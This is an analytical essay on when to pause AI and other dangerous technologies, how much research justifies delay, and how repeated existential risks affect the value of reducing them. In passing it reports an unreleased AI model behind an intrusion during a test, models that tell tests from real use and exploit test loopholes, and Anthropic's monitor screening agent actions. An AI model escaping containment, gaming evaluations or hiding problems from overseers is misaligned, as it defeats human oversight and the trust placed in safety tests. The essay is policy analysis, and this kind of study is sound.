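| Engineered pandemics, at Ord's figure of about 3% a century | 0.03% |

A year's delay adds about 0.033 percent of risk, and the safety research done in that year removes about 30 times as much. On these figures, moving faster would be safer only if safety research needed more than about 1,500 years to remove the 50 percent risk. If weaker AI made engineered pandemics five times as likely, a year's delay would still remove more than six times as much risk as it added.

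The comparison is only as reliable as the guess of 1 percentage point a year. It also assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove the other risks, which is the main reason to want one early. McAleese thinks the best argument for haste is that future technologies such as advanced synthetic biology might let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe.

### Bostrom's case for a shorter wait

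Bostrom reaches a much more impatient conclusion in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, because he measures the life expectancy of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and raise this to 1,400. Launching it immediately then increases average life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent. The average gain disappears at these thresholds, but Bostrom does not call them acceptable levels of risk.

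A more realistic version of the decision also includes the option to wait for safety research. The table shows the best waiting time in Bostrom's basic model for two starting levels of risk. The model assumes that each year of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once |
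| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delaying the launch is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI falls faster than people lose their chance to benefit. In this model, a person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year before the launch. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the gain from waiting equals the loss when the risk reaches about 19 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent falls to that level in eight months.

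Someone who wanted to maximize humanity's chance of survival would replace the 2.5 percent with the yearly risk of other existential catastrophes. With the 0.033 percent from the previous calculation, the same model gives a wait of roughly 40 years and a launch risk of about 0.3 percent. If other existential risks were 1 percent a year, the best wait would be about eight years. Both calculations use the same assumptions about AI safety, so the difference between eight months and 40 years comes from what people want to protect.

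About 170,000 people die every day, so a 40-year wait would include some 2.5 billion deaths at the present rate, many of which a successful superintelligence might prevent, but launching at a 19 percent risk would endanger everyone alive and all future generations. Bostrom left existential risk for later work and told commenters that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper gives little support to acceleration for those aiming to reduce existential risk, because it does not count the loss of future generations.

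*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that better safety techniques will not always reduce existential risk, because people who care mainly about their own survival may accept more risk than is good for humanity. For instance, a technique that cut the risk from 60 to 15 percent might persuade a developer to launch immediately instead of waiting for the risk to fall further.

### When to pause, and how a pause can fail

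Bostrom recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn more from a month of work on the actual system than from a month on earlier models. In his main scenarios, safety research goes very fast for the first 3.6 months after superintelligence becomes possible, then fairly fast for another year. The best pause is often exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. The calculated pause lengths therefore add little to his assumptions, but the argument that a late pause achieves more per month is plausible.

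It also requires that the system be safe to study. An unreleased OpenAI research model was behind the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test. A developer who pauses only once a system can escape might therefore pause too late.

Bostrom describes several other ways a pause can fail. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again. Work may move to less careful companies or to the military, and enforcement may require a powerful system of control that someone later misuses. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could leap ahead when it ends, so the transition would come later but less gradually.

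The drawbacks of delay vary greatly between technologies. A ban on creating mirror life would sacrifice few benefits, there is no race to stop, and nobody expects mirror organisms to protect humanity from other risks. A pause in AI would have to stop competing companies and governments, and it would postpone a technology that might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. The case for delaying mirror life is strong even for someone who doubts that it would be catastrophic, while the case for delaying AI depends on how large its risk is, how fast safety research can reduce it, and whether rivals would stop too.

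## When research is worth its delay

A pause in AI, or in any other dangerous technology, reduces risk only if people use the extra time well, and much of what they could do with it is research. But research takes time of its own, and it can occupy people who might otherwise be building protection. How much delay it justifies depends on what the researchers are trying to do:

- Searching means looking for risks that nobody has noticed.
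- Assessment means finding out how serious a known risk is.
- Protection research develops something that lowers a risk, such as a vaccine or a way to control AI systems.

Protection research can lower a risk directly, whereas searching and assessment lower it only if someone acts differently as a result. For example, experts and superforecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Finding out which group is right could be very valuable to a government considering a measure that only the experts' higher estimate justifies, but it would be worth nothing if both estimates justified the measure.

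People must also get the answer while they can still use it, and be willing to use it. The 1992 warning about mirror organisms had little value for decades because almost nobody acted on it.

### Studying first or starting now

Suppose exactly one of two possible dangers is real, and each is equally likely to be the real one. A two-year study would show which. Researchers can do the study first and then work only on the real danger, or they can skip it and divide their effort equally between the two.

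| Years left | Years of work on the real danger, studying first | Years of work on the real danger, splitting effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

If *T* years remain and a study takes *s* years, studying first leaves *T* − *s* years to work on the real danger, while splitting the time evenly leaves *T*/2. Studying first is better when *T* − *s* > *T*/2, which means the study must take less than half the remaining time.

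This rule assumes that the dangers are equally likely, that the study is always right, and that nobody works on protection during the study. Changing any of these assumptions can change the limit a lot.

| Situation with ten years left | Longest study worth doing |
|---|---|
| The original example | 5 years |
| One danger is 90 percent likely to be the real one | 1 year |
| There are five equally likely dangers instead of two | 8 years |
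| The study gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time | 3.75 years |
| A tenth of the researchers do the study while the rest split their effort | 9.1 years |

The last row matters most in practice, because few studies need every researcher. With three years left, a two-year study by a tenth of the researchers would allow 1.9 years of work on the real danger, compared with 1.5 years without the study. A short deadline is therefore mainly a reason to avoid studies that delay all other work.

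The rule also assumes that every extra year of work helps, but some protection is useless until it is finished. Suppose ten years are left, the study takes two, and protection against either danger takes a fixed amount of full-time work. If each takes five years or less, researchers can finish both without the study. If each takes more than eight, they can't finish either after the study, so their best chance is to pick one danger at random and start right away. The study helps only if protection takes between five and eight years.

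Usually nobody knows the deadline. If the danger is equally likely to arrive in three years or in ten, studying first gives either one year or eight years of work on the real danger, an average of 4.5. Splitting gives either one and a half years or five, an average of 3.25. The advantage of studying first is smaller if early years of work are worth more than later ones, as they may be. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the gain from studying first when the danger arrives late only slightly outweighs the loss when it arrives early.

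### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice over AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make protection impossible if AI capabilities advance suddenly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that ineffective measures can become entrenched, so acting early may do lasting harm.

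Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A government that waits for test results may therefore get a less reliable answer than it expected, which reduces how long it is worth waiting.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes governments systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect the industries. These cases show that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is usually wrong, because both dangers turned out to be real and a fair count would also include false alarms.

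Their proposal is more useful than their precedents. They want the first AI regulations to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules. Such rules avoid much of the dilemma because companies can supply evidence while they and everyone else carry on working, just as most researchers can carry on when a study occupies only a tenth of them.

Another partial solution is to decide in advance what evidence will lead to action. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of this general kind in 2025. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, some frameworks call for specific protective measures when new evidence of danger appears, while others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The difference matters when tests are unreliable. A company using the first approach carries on as before if a test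 misses a dangerous ability, while a company using the second has a reason to hold the model back if a test is inconclusive.

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the measure it sets off. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks of a certain length, and the protective measure takes a year. Work on the measure then has to begin when AI can complete tasks one eighth of the dangerous length, rather than a little under a third, as at the earlier pace.

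People may not notice in time that a model has passed the trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR published this finding nearly four months after that date. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it could have almost doubled by then.

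### Looking for risks nobody has noticed

All of this assumes someone has already identified the danger. Horizon scanning is an organized search for important threats and opportunities that a field has not yet recognized. The Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief recommended that governments include unprecedented technological risks in their scans. It also suggested paying scientists and engineers to report on dangers from their own fields and specify the circumstances that would lead to disaster.

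Conservation scientists have one of the longest records of such scans. They chose 15 little-known issues in their first annual scan, in 2009, and reviewed them ten years later. By then, five of the issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. However, the organizers were judging their own choices.

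This success rate does not show how many important developments the scan missed. To measure that, someone would have to list the decade's biggest surprises without looking at the scan, then check how many of them it included. A scan for existential risks would probably have a much lower success rate, since very few new technologies could kill everyone.

Naming a danger is also easier than working out its consequences. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes that the previous scan, in 2020, identified the risk of diseases spreading from animals to people before COVID-19 appeared. But the scanners did not consider what such a pandemic would do to conservation. The organizers of the annual scans find that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonizing the Atlantic, do better than vague ones, which are hard to respond to.

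Scanning costs very little. The annual conservation scan has a total budget of £9,000 and often spends less, according to Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019). At that price, a scan would be worthwhile even if it found only one serious danger in several decades, provided people acted on it. Over the decade after the first scan, 12 conservation organizations became more aware of most of the issues it identified and more involved in them, but that might have happened without the scan.

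### How much to spend on unknown risks

There is a case for spending far more on research. Ord, in *The Precipice*, imagines asking scientists in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have left out nuclear weapons, because fission was not discovered until 1938, and AI, which scientists did not seriously discuss until the 1950s. Most of the risks Ord considers largest were noticed only recently. If this pattern continues, some of the worst risks may not have been identified yet.

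Some unknown dangers may already be possible, as nuclear winter was before scientists described it. Thinking harder about existing technology might uncover such dangers. Dangers that depend on future inventions are harder to find this way, and it may be better to look for them when the relevant research begins.

Estimates of the total risk from unforeseen sources differ widely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30 over the next century, the same as for engineered pandemics. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the risk from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 percent, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure. Even that figure was higher than their estimate for any known risk except AI.

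Recent risks may look larger than older ones partly because people know less about them. Asteroids might seem a likely cause of extinction to someone who knew only how violent an impact can be, but humanity's long survival shows that fatal impacts are rare. New technologies have no such record to lower the estimates. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but it does not make the risks small. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens can do things that nothing could do for most of human history.

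A different objection is that the list of broad categories of risk may already be nearly complete. Mirror life, for example, surprised most biologists, but it is still a danger from engineered organisms, and some existing protections against pathogens would help against it. Discoveries like this strengthen the case for general measures more than the case for a separate program on unknown risks.

AI might also make the question less important. A trustworthy superintelligent system might find and remove dangers people had missed, while one that took control would leave people no chance to respond to anything else. This argument is weaker if advanced AI is decades away, or if it leads to new dangers faster than it removes old ones.

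Another reason Ord doesn't set his estimate higher is that humanity may take existential risk more seriously by the time new dangers appear. But this can justify doing less now only if that change would happen without today's efforts, and if it depends on those efforts, it is a reason to make them.

The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows what to do about an unidentified danger, and many known dangers still lack basic protection. Suppose a search program found half of all unforeseen dangers early, and early notice removed a fifth of the risk from each. The program would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe this century by about 0.3 percentage points on Ord's estimate and by 0.01 points on Pamlin and Armstrong's. A scan costing a few thousand pounds a year is worth funding on either estimate, but a program costing billions would be worth funding only if the risk were closer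 to Ord's estimate.

### The case for leaving research to AI

If AI will soon do research much better than people, much of today's research may be wasted effort. AI already does a growing share of the work at leading AI companies. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI contributed to more than 90 percent of the research, though it did none of it fully autonomously. These are Anthropic's own measurements.

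As an outside check, METR examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

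The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. It is also unclear how far the result applies to research without definite right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

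Postponing research can make sense if AI will soon speed it up. Suppose a project would take people four years, and in two years AI will make research ten times faster. If people start now, they finish half the project in those two years, and AI does the rest in about ten weeks. If they wait, AI does the whole project in about five months. Two years of human work would therefore bring the result forward by only about ten weeks. If AI only doubled the speed of research, starting now would bring the result forward by a year.

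Postponing research is most attractive when AI is already good at the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lagging behind them in choosing goals. That gap may be closing. According to The Next Web, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects, and Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

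Some work cannot be sped up in this way. A trial that follows patients for a year takes a year no matter who designs it, and many experiments on plants, animals and ecosystems cannot be shortened either. Building trust between governments also takes time. People who expect powerful AI soon have good reason to start these projects now and leave data analysis or routine programming for later.

### What could go wrong with waiting

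AI that can do useful safety research may arrive at about the same time as AI that is dangerous. Suppose that at today's pace the useful systems would arrive six months earlier, and that they make safety research ten times faster. If nothing else sped up, those six months would provide five years' worth of safety research. If the useful systems also make the development of dangerous AI ten times faster, the gap shrinks to about 18 days, in which safety researchers do only six months' worth of work. Clinical trials, software repairs and legislation do not get ten times faster, so less of that work would get done in the 18 days than in the original six months.

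The outcome therefore depends on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with everything else, and companies can influence this. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12 percent of the computing power used for research carried out by AI. Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so these figures are probably somewhat low. Even so, a plan to have AI solve the safety problem would need companies to devote much more of their AI research to safety.

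People also have to know whether they can trust the results. Anthropic worries that when AI systems build their successors, rare cases of bad behavior could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted in The Decoder. An AI system with such a fault might do poor safety research or hide problems in the next system. Anthropic screens every action its research agents take. In August it blocked more than 20,000 actions, about one in 47,000, but the number it should have blocked and missed is unknown.

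Research is safer to delegate to AI when people can check the answer more easily than they can find it. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, and programmers can confirm a software flaw by reproducing it. No comparable test exists for an argument that a new AI system will behave well in situations nobody has tried. People therefore need better ways to check AI's work before they depend on it, and they cannot rely on an untrusted system to supply them.

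AI can also speed up harmful research, whether or not the AI is trustworthy. The same skills could help someone design a pathogen or complete the remaining steps toward mirror life. If AI makes an attacker's research five times faster and a defender's research twice as fast, waiting for AI leaves the defender worse off. Defenders can gain more than attackers where they get better systems first, as they sometimes have in cybersecurity.

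Some leaders of AI companies want to slow this process down. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that people must avoid letting AI improve itself repeatedly without human oversight. He discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough.

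Such limits would make capability research wait for safety research to catch up, so the two speed-ups would not cancel out. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn in later stages of training, and a company that was the only one to keep to the limits might fall behind its rivals. According to Clark, leaders and staff of the major Western AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Those tools have to be ready before AI can do the research by itself, so people cannot leave them for AI to finish later.

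## What averting one risk is worth if others keep arriving

Tools for controlling automated AI research would protect people from one danger. If an equally serious danger arrives a few decades later, and then another, surviving the first is worth less than it might seem. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates how much less, and concludes that, on a wide range of assumptions, a high estimate of existential risk implies that reducing it is less valuable.

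### The Simple Model

Thorstad begins with what he calls the Simple Model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same chance of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*n*, so the expected value of the future is

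*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. If they survive, they gain this century's *v* and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which add up to *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out. The table shows this for a cut of one tenth.

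| Risk per century | Added chance of surviving this century | Value of surviving it | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1.7 points | 6*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 50 | 0.2 points | 50*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 points | 1,000*v* | 0.1*v* |

When the risk is high, cutting it by a tenth is more likely to save humanity, but a later danger will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. If the risk is one in six per century, which is Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, survivors can expect only about five more centuries. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one *v*.

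One *v* is still a great deal, since it is the value of a hundred years of everybody's lives. Thorstad is disputing the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable than this one supports that claim only a little if the risk stays high. If the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, a one-tenth cut is worth 0.6*v* at a risk of one in six, compared with 50*v* at one in 500.

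### If the risk falls

The Simple Model assumes that the risk never changes. If the risk is instead 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 1,000 in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v* rather than 6*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds one sixtieth to the chance of survival, so it is worth about 16.7*v*, or 167 times as much as in the Simple Model.

In general, if the risk falls to *r*ₗ after this century, the cut is worth *frv*/*r*ₗ. The cut is therefore worth more the higher the risk is now and the lower it is later. The view that risk is unusually high now but will soon be low is called the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan.

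The fall has to be large and come soon. The next table applies Thorstad's formula to a one-tenth cut in this century's risk.

| Centuries at 1 in 6 | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7*v* | 16.7*v* | 167*v* |
| 2 | 1.4*v* | 13.9*v* | 139*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 3.3*v* | 32*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on protection, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

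Even a small chance that the risk will later fall raises the value of reducing it now. If there is a 10 percent chance that it will fall to 1 in 1,000 per century after this one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.8*v*, and even a 1 percent chance makes the cut worth 0.27*v*. A commenter on Michael Dickens's essay *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* adds that assuming a constant high risk implies absurd confidence in doom. At one in six per century, humanity's chance of lasting a million years, as mammal species typically do, would be about one in 10^792. This is a serious objection to using the Simple Model by itself, but it doesn't show how likely a large fall is.

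### Reasons to expect a fall

A gradual decline in risk would have much the same effect as a sudden fall. But Thorstad points out that people who blame technology for the risk then have to explain why it would decline while technology advances rapidly. He examines three explanations.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a 167-fold fall in risk, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 1,000, and tests it with the example of international unity. A government that represents 5 percent of the world's people would have at most 20 times as much reason to pay for safety if it represented everyone. This suggests that unity would not reduce the risk enough, but doesn't prove it, because a government with 20 times the motive might cut the risk by more than a factor of 20.

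The second explanation is that richer societies should spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of this process, risk rises at first and then falls toward zero. Thorstad objects that in the model the risk comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. And the model assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which they seldom do for a global public good. Aschenbrenner's 2024 version with Philip Trammell also includes risky technological experiments, which partly answers the first objection.

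Settling other planets is the third. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000. A hostile superintelligent AI could probably reach a colony on Mars, and so could people spreading an engineered pathogen. Settlements many light-years apart would be safer, but they are thousands of years in the future.

Thorstad leaves out AI, saying only that the question is too large for his paper, but AI is now the most important reason people give for expecting existential risk to fall. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, who thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilization to stop biological threats, well-behaved AI to block badly behaved AI, and AI police to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction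 for billions of years.

The larger figures hold only if humanity gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI and AI also removes most of the other risks. Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of his one in six to AI. Without AI, the other risks he lists would leave about 7 percent a century. If risk fell only to that level, a one-tenth cut in risk now would be worth just 0.2*v*.

*Charting the precipice* (David Bernard, Rethink Priorities, 2023) lists five conditions for that. A well-behaved AI would have to be able to solve the other risks, stop any dangerous AI that came later, stay well behaved indefinitely, and never come under the control of people who would misuse it. There would also have to be no unknown dangers that it failed to anticipate. If each condition independently had a 75 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 24 percent. If each had a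 50 percent chance, it would be 3 percent.

Bernard's full list has 18 premises, including several about ethics and how good the future would be, and he thinks a low probability for the whole argument is reasonable. But the conditions are not really independent, because an AI that could solve other risks would probably also be good at stopping dangerous AI. Even a 3 percent chance would make a one-tenth cut worth 0.6*v*, six times the Simple Model's figure. Thorstad's doubts are good reasons not to count on a fall in risk, but they don't justify ignoring the possibility.

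Political change could also lower the risk. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies, argues that a world system of governance, if one emerged, would significantly reduce extinction risk, including from new technologies. But a system powerful enough to keep that risk low forever could become a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

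### Several dangerous periods, and effects that fade

Humanity might also go through one dangerous period, have some safe centuries and then face another. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, models this possibility and varies how long a reduction in risk lasts. The table converts some of his results into days of human life at its 2023 scale and quality. These results are for a cut of one ten-thousandth of the risk and assume that every year has equal value.

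| How long the cut lasts | Risk never falls | One dangerous period | Two dangerous periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 days | 3.2 days | 2.7 days |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days | 26 days |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days | 62 days |
| 2,000 years | 16 days | 114 days | 140 days |

If humanity has a four in five chance of surviving a second dangerous period, that period lowers the value of a short-lived cut in risk by only about a fifth. Ten further periods with the same odds would leave about 11 percent of the value. The Simple Model is the extreme case in which the dangerous periods never end.

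A cut in risk that lasts 50 years is about ten times as valuable as one that lasts five. Extending it beyond a century adds much less, because the first dangerous period is over by then and little risk is left to reduce. A cut that lasts 2,000 years is worth more if there are two dangerous periods than if there is one, because it also reduces risk during the second.

Muñoz Morán doubts that many reductions in risk will last more than 50 years. A law limiting the computing power available for AI might last only until the next election. A shield against asteroids could work for thousands of years, but few measures would last that long. Other people might have taken the same step later. If they would have passed the law in five years, passing it today may add only five years of protection, however long the law lasts.

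### Single fixes and lasting institutions

A fix for one technology reduces only part of a century's risk. If a danger makes up a tenth of the total, halving it cuts the total by 5 percent, which is worth 0.05*v* in the Simple Model. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) shows how much the remaining dangers can matter by revising Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1 percent of its existing level. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, assuming humanity would otherwise last a million years.

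If total existential risk is 20 percent a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If, in addition, the spending reduces risk only this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. At a total risk of 1 percent a century, the first correction makes almost no difference. Both corrections assume that the total risk stays constant, so a large fall in risk after this century would restore much of the original value.

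Institutions that keep risk low might do better than single fixes. The next table applies the same models to a 10% cut in total risk that lasts for different periods.

| How long the cut lasts | Risk stays at 1 in 6 | Risk falls to 1 in 1,000 after this century |
|---|---|---|
| This century | 0.10*v* | 16.7*v* |
| Five centuries | 0.37*v* | 17.0*v* |
| Forever | 0.67*v* | 111*v* |

An institution that works for five centuries is nearly four times as valuable as a fix that lasts one century if the risk persists, but hardly more valuable if the risk falls anyway. Reaching 111*v* requires an institution that keeps working for about 100,000 years. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will last nearly that long, and no human institution has so far.

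Institutions look much more valuable if they could cause the fall in risk. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance that risk falls to 1 in 1,000 would be worth about 8.3*v*. If that chance started at 10 percent, an institution that raised it to 11 percent would do nearly five times as much good as cutting this century's risk by one-tenth. Nobody knows which would be easier to achieve.

Dickens argues for lasting institutions partly because reducing risk becomes more valuable as the risk falls. Halving a risk of 50 percent a century extends humanity's expected future from two centuries to four, and halving it again extends it to eight. He thinks most present efforts, such as disarmament treaties, will lose their effect within decades, while governments reformed to protect future generations would continue to address new dangers. But he gives only a one-in-three chance that extra work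 on long-term risk does more good per dollar than work on near-term risk, and he accepts that such reform may be too difficult.

An institution may also take too long to build. One that needed 20 years would be ready at the end of 2046, eight years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. One of Dickens's commenters points out that a catastrophe before then would destroy the institution along with everything else. Dickens agrees that near-term work is almost certainly better if the risk is one in six this century and one in six for all later centuries combined. If the risk is 10 percent this century and 90 percent afterwards, he thinks institutions would probably be better, but he considers those figures unlikely.

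Urgent fixes should come first where a serious danger may be only a few years away, because an institution can help with later dangers only if people survive the earlier ones. People can still design these fixes to last. For example, an agency that checks DNA suppliers can keep adding newly discovered threats to its list.

### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments can justify much more spending without settling any of this. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They expect a ten-year program against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion, and think it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

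1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the program lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. Treating the whole benefit as arriving after ten years, and discounting it at 7 percent a year, leaves $646 billion.
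5. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes their share $517 billion.

The program therefore passes even if we give future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a typical value for a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment rather than a measurement. If we count only living Americans, the program breaks even at a reduction of about 0.08 points, a small part of the 1.85 percent risk for the decade that Shulman and Thornley derive from Ord's estimates. If the risk is a tenth as large, the program would have to remove about 40 percent of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

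The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because preventing smaller disasters could be enough to justify them. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than the pandemic measures would cost, and they make up more than nine tenths of the program's itemized budget. AI safety needs a different argument, but Shulman and Thornley budget at most $10 billion for it. On their figures, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points.

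Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test and further spending has diminishing returns. This is plausible where governments still spend little. But they put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, and philanthropic funders alone now give many times that, so some of the cheapest opportunities may already have been funded.

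Thorstad accepts that his argument does not affect measures whose benefits to living people already justify their cost. The dispute about later centuries therefore matters very little to a government deciding over the next few years whether to pay for pathogen detection or AI safety research.

Whether other risks keep arriving matters more for measures that do little for people alive today. Shelters that let a few thousand survivors rebuild would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test unless citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. Shulman and Thornley calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think would be enough for extensive shelters. Delaying AI by decades could harm people alive today far more than paying for shelters would, because they could die before receiving cures that AI would have brought sooner. The case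 for a delay therefore depends heavily on what the later future is worth.

Private donors also face a harder test than governments, because they can save lives cheaply in other ways. If people in all countries are counted, Shulman and Thornley's program would save an expected five million lives at about $80,000 each. If it lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life would cost $16,000. Thorstad cites an estimate that malaria bed nets save a life for $5,000. The $10 billion for AI safety would match that if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. A donor who expects a smaller reduction can still prefer AI safety, but only by counting future generations, and then the choice depends on whether the risk will fall over time.
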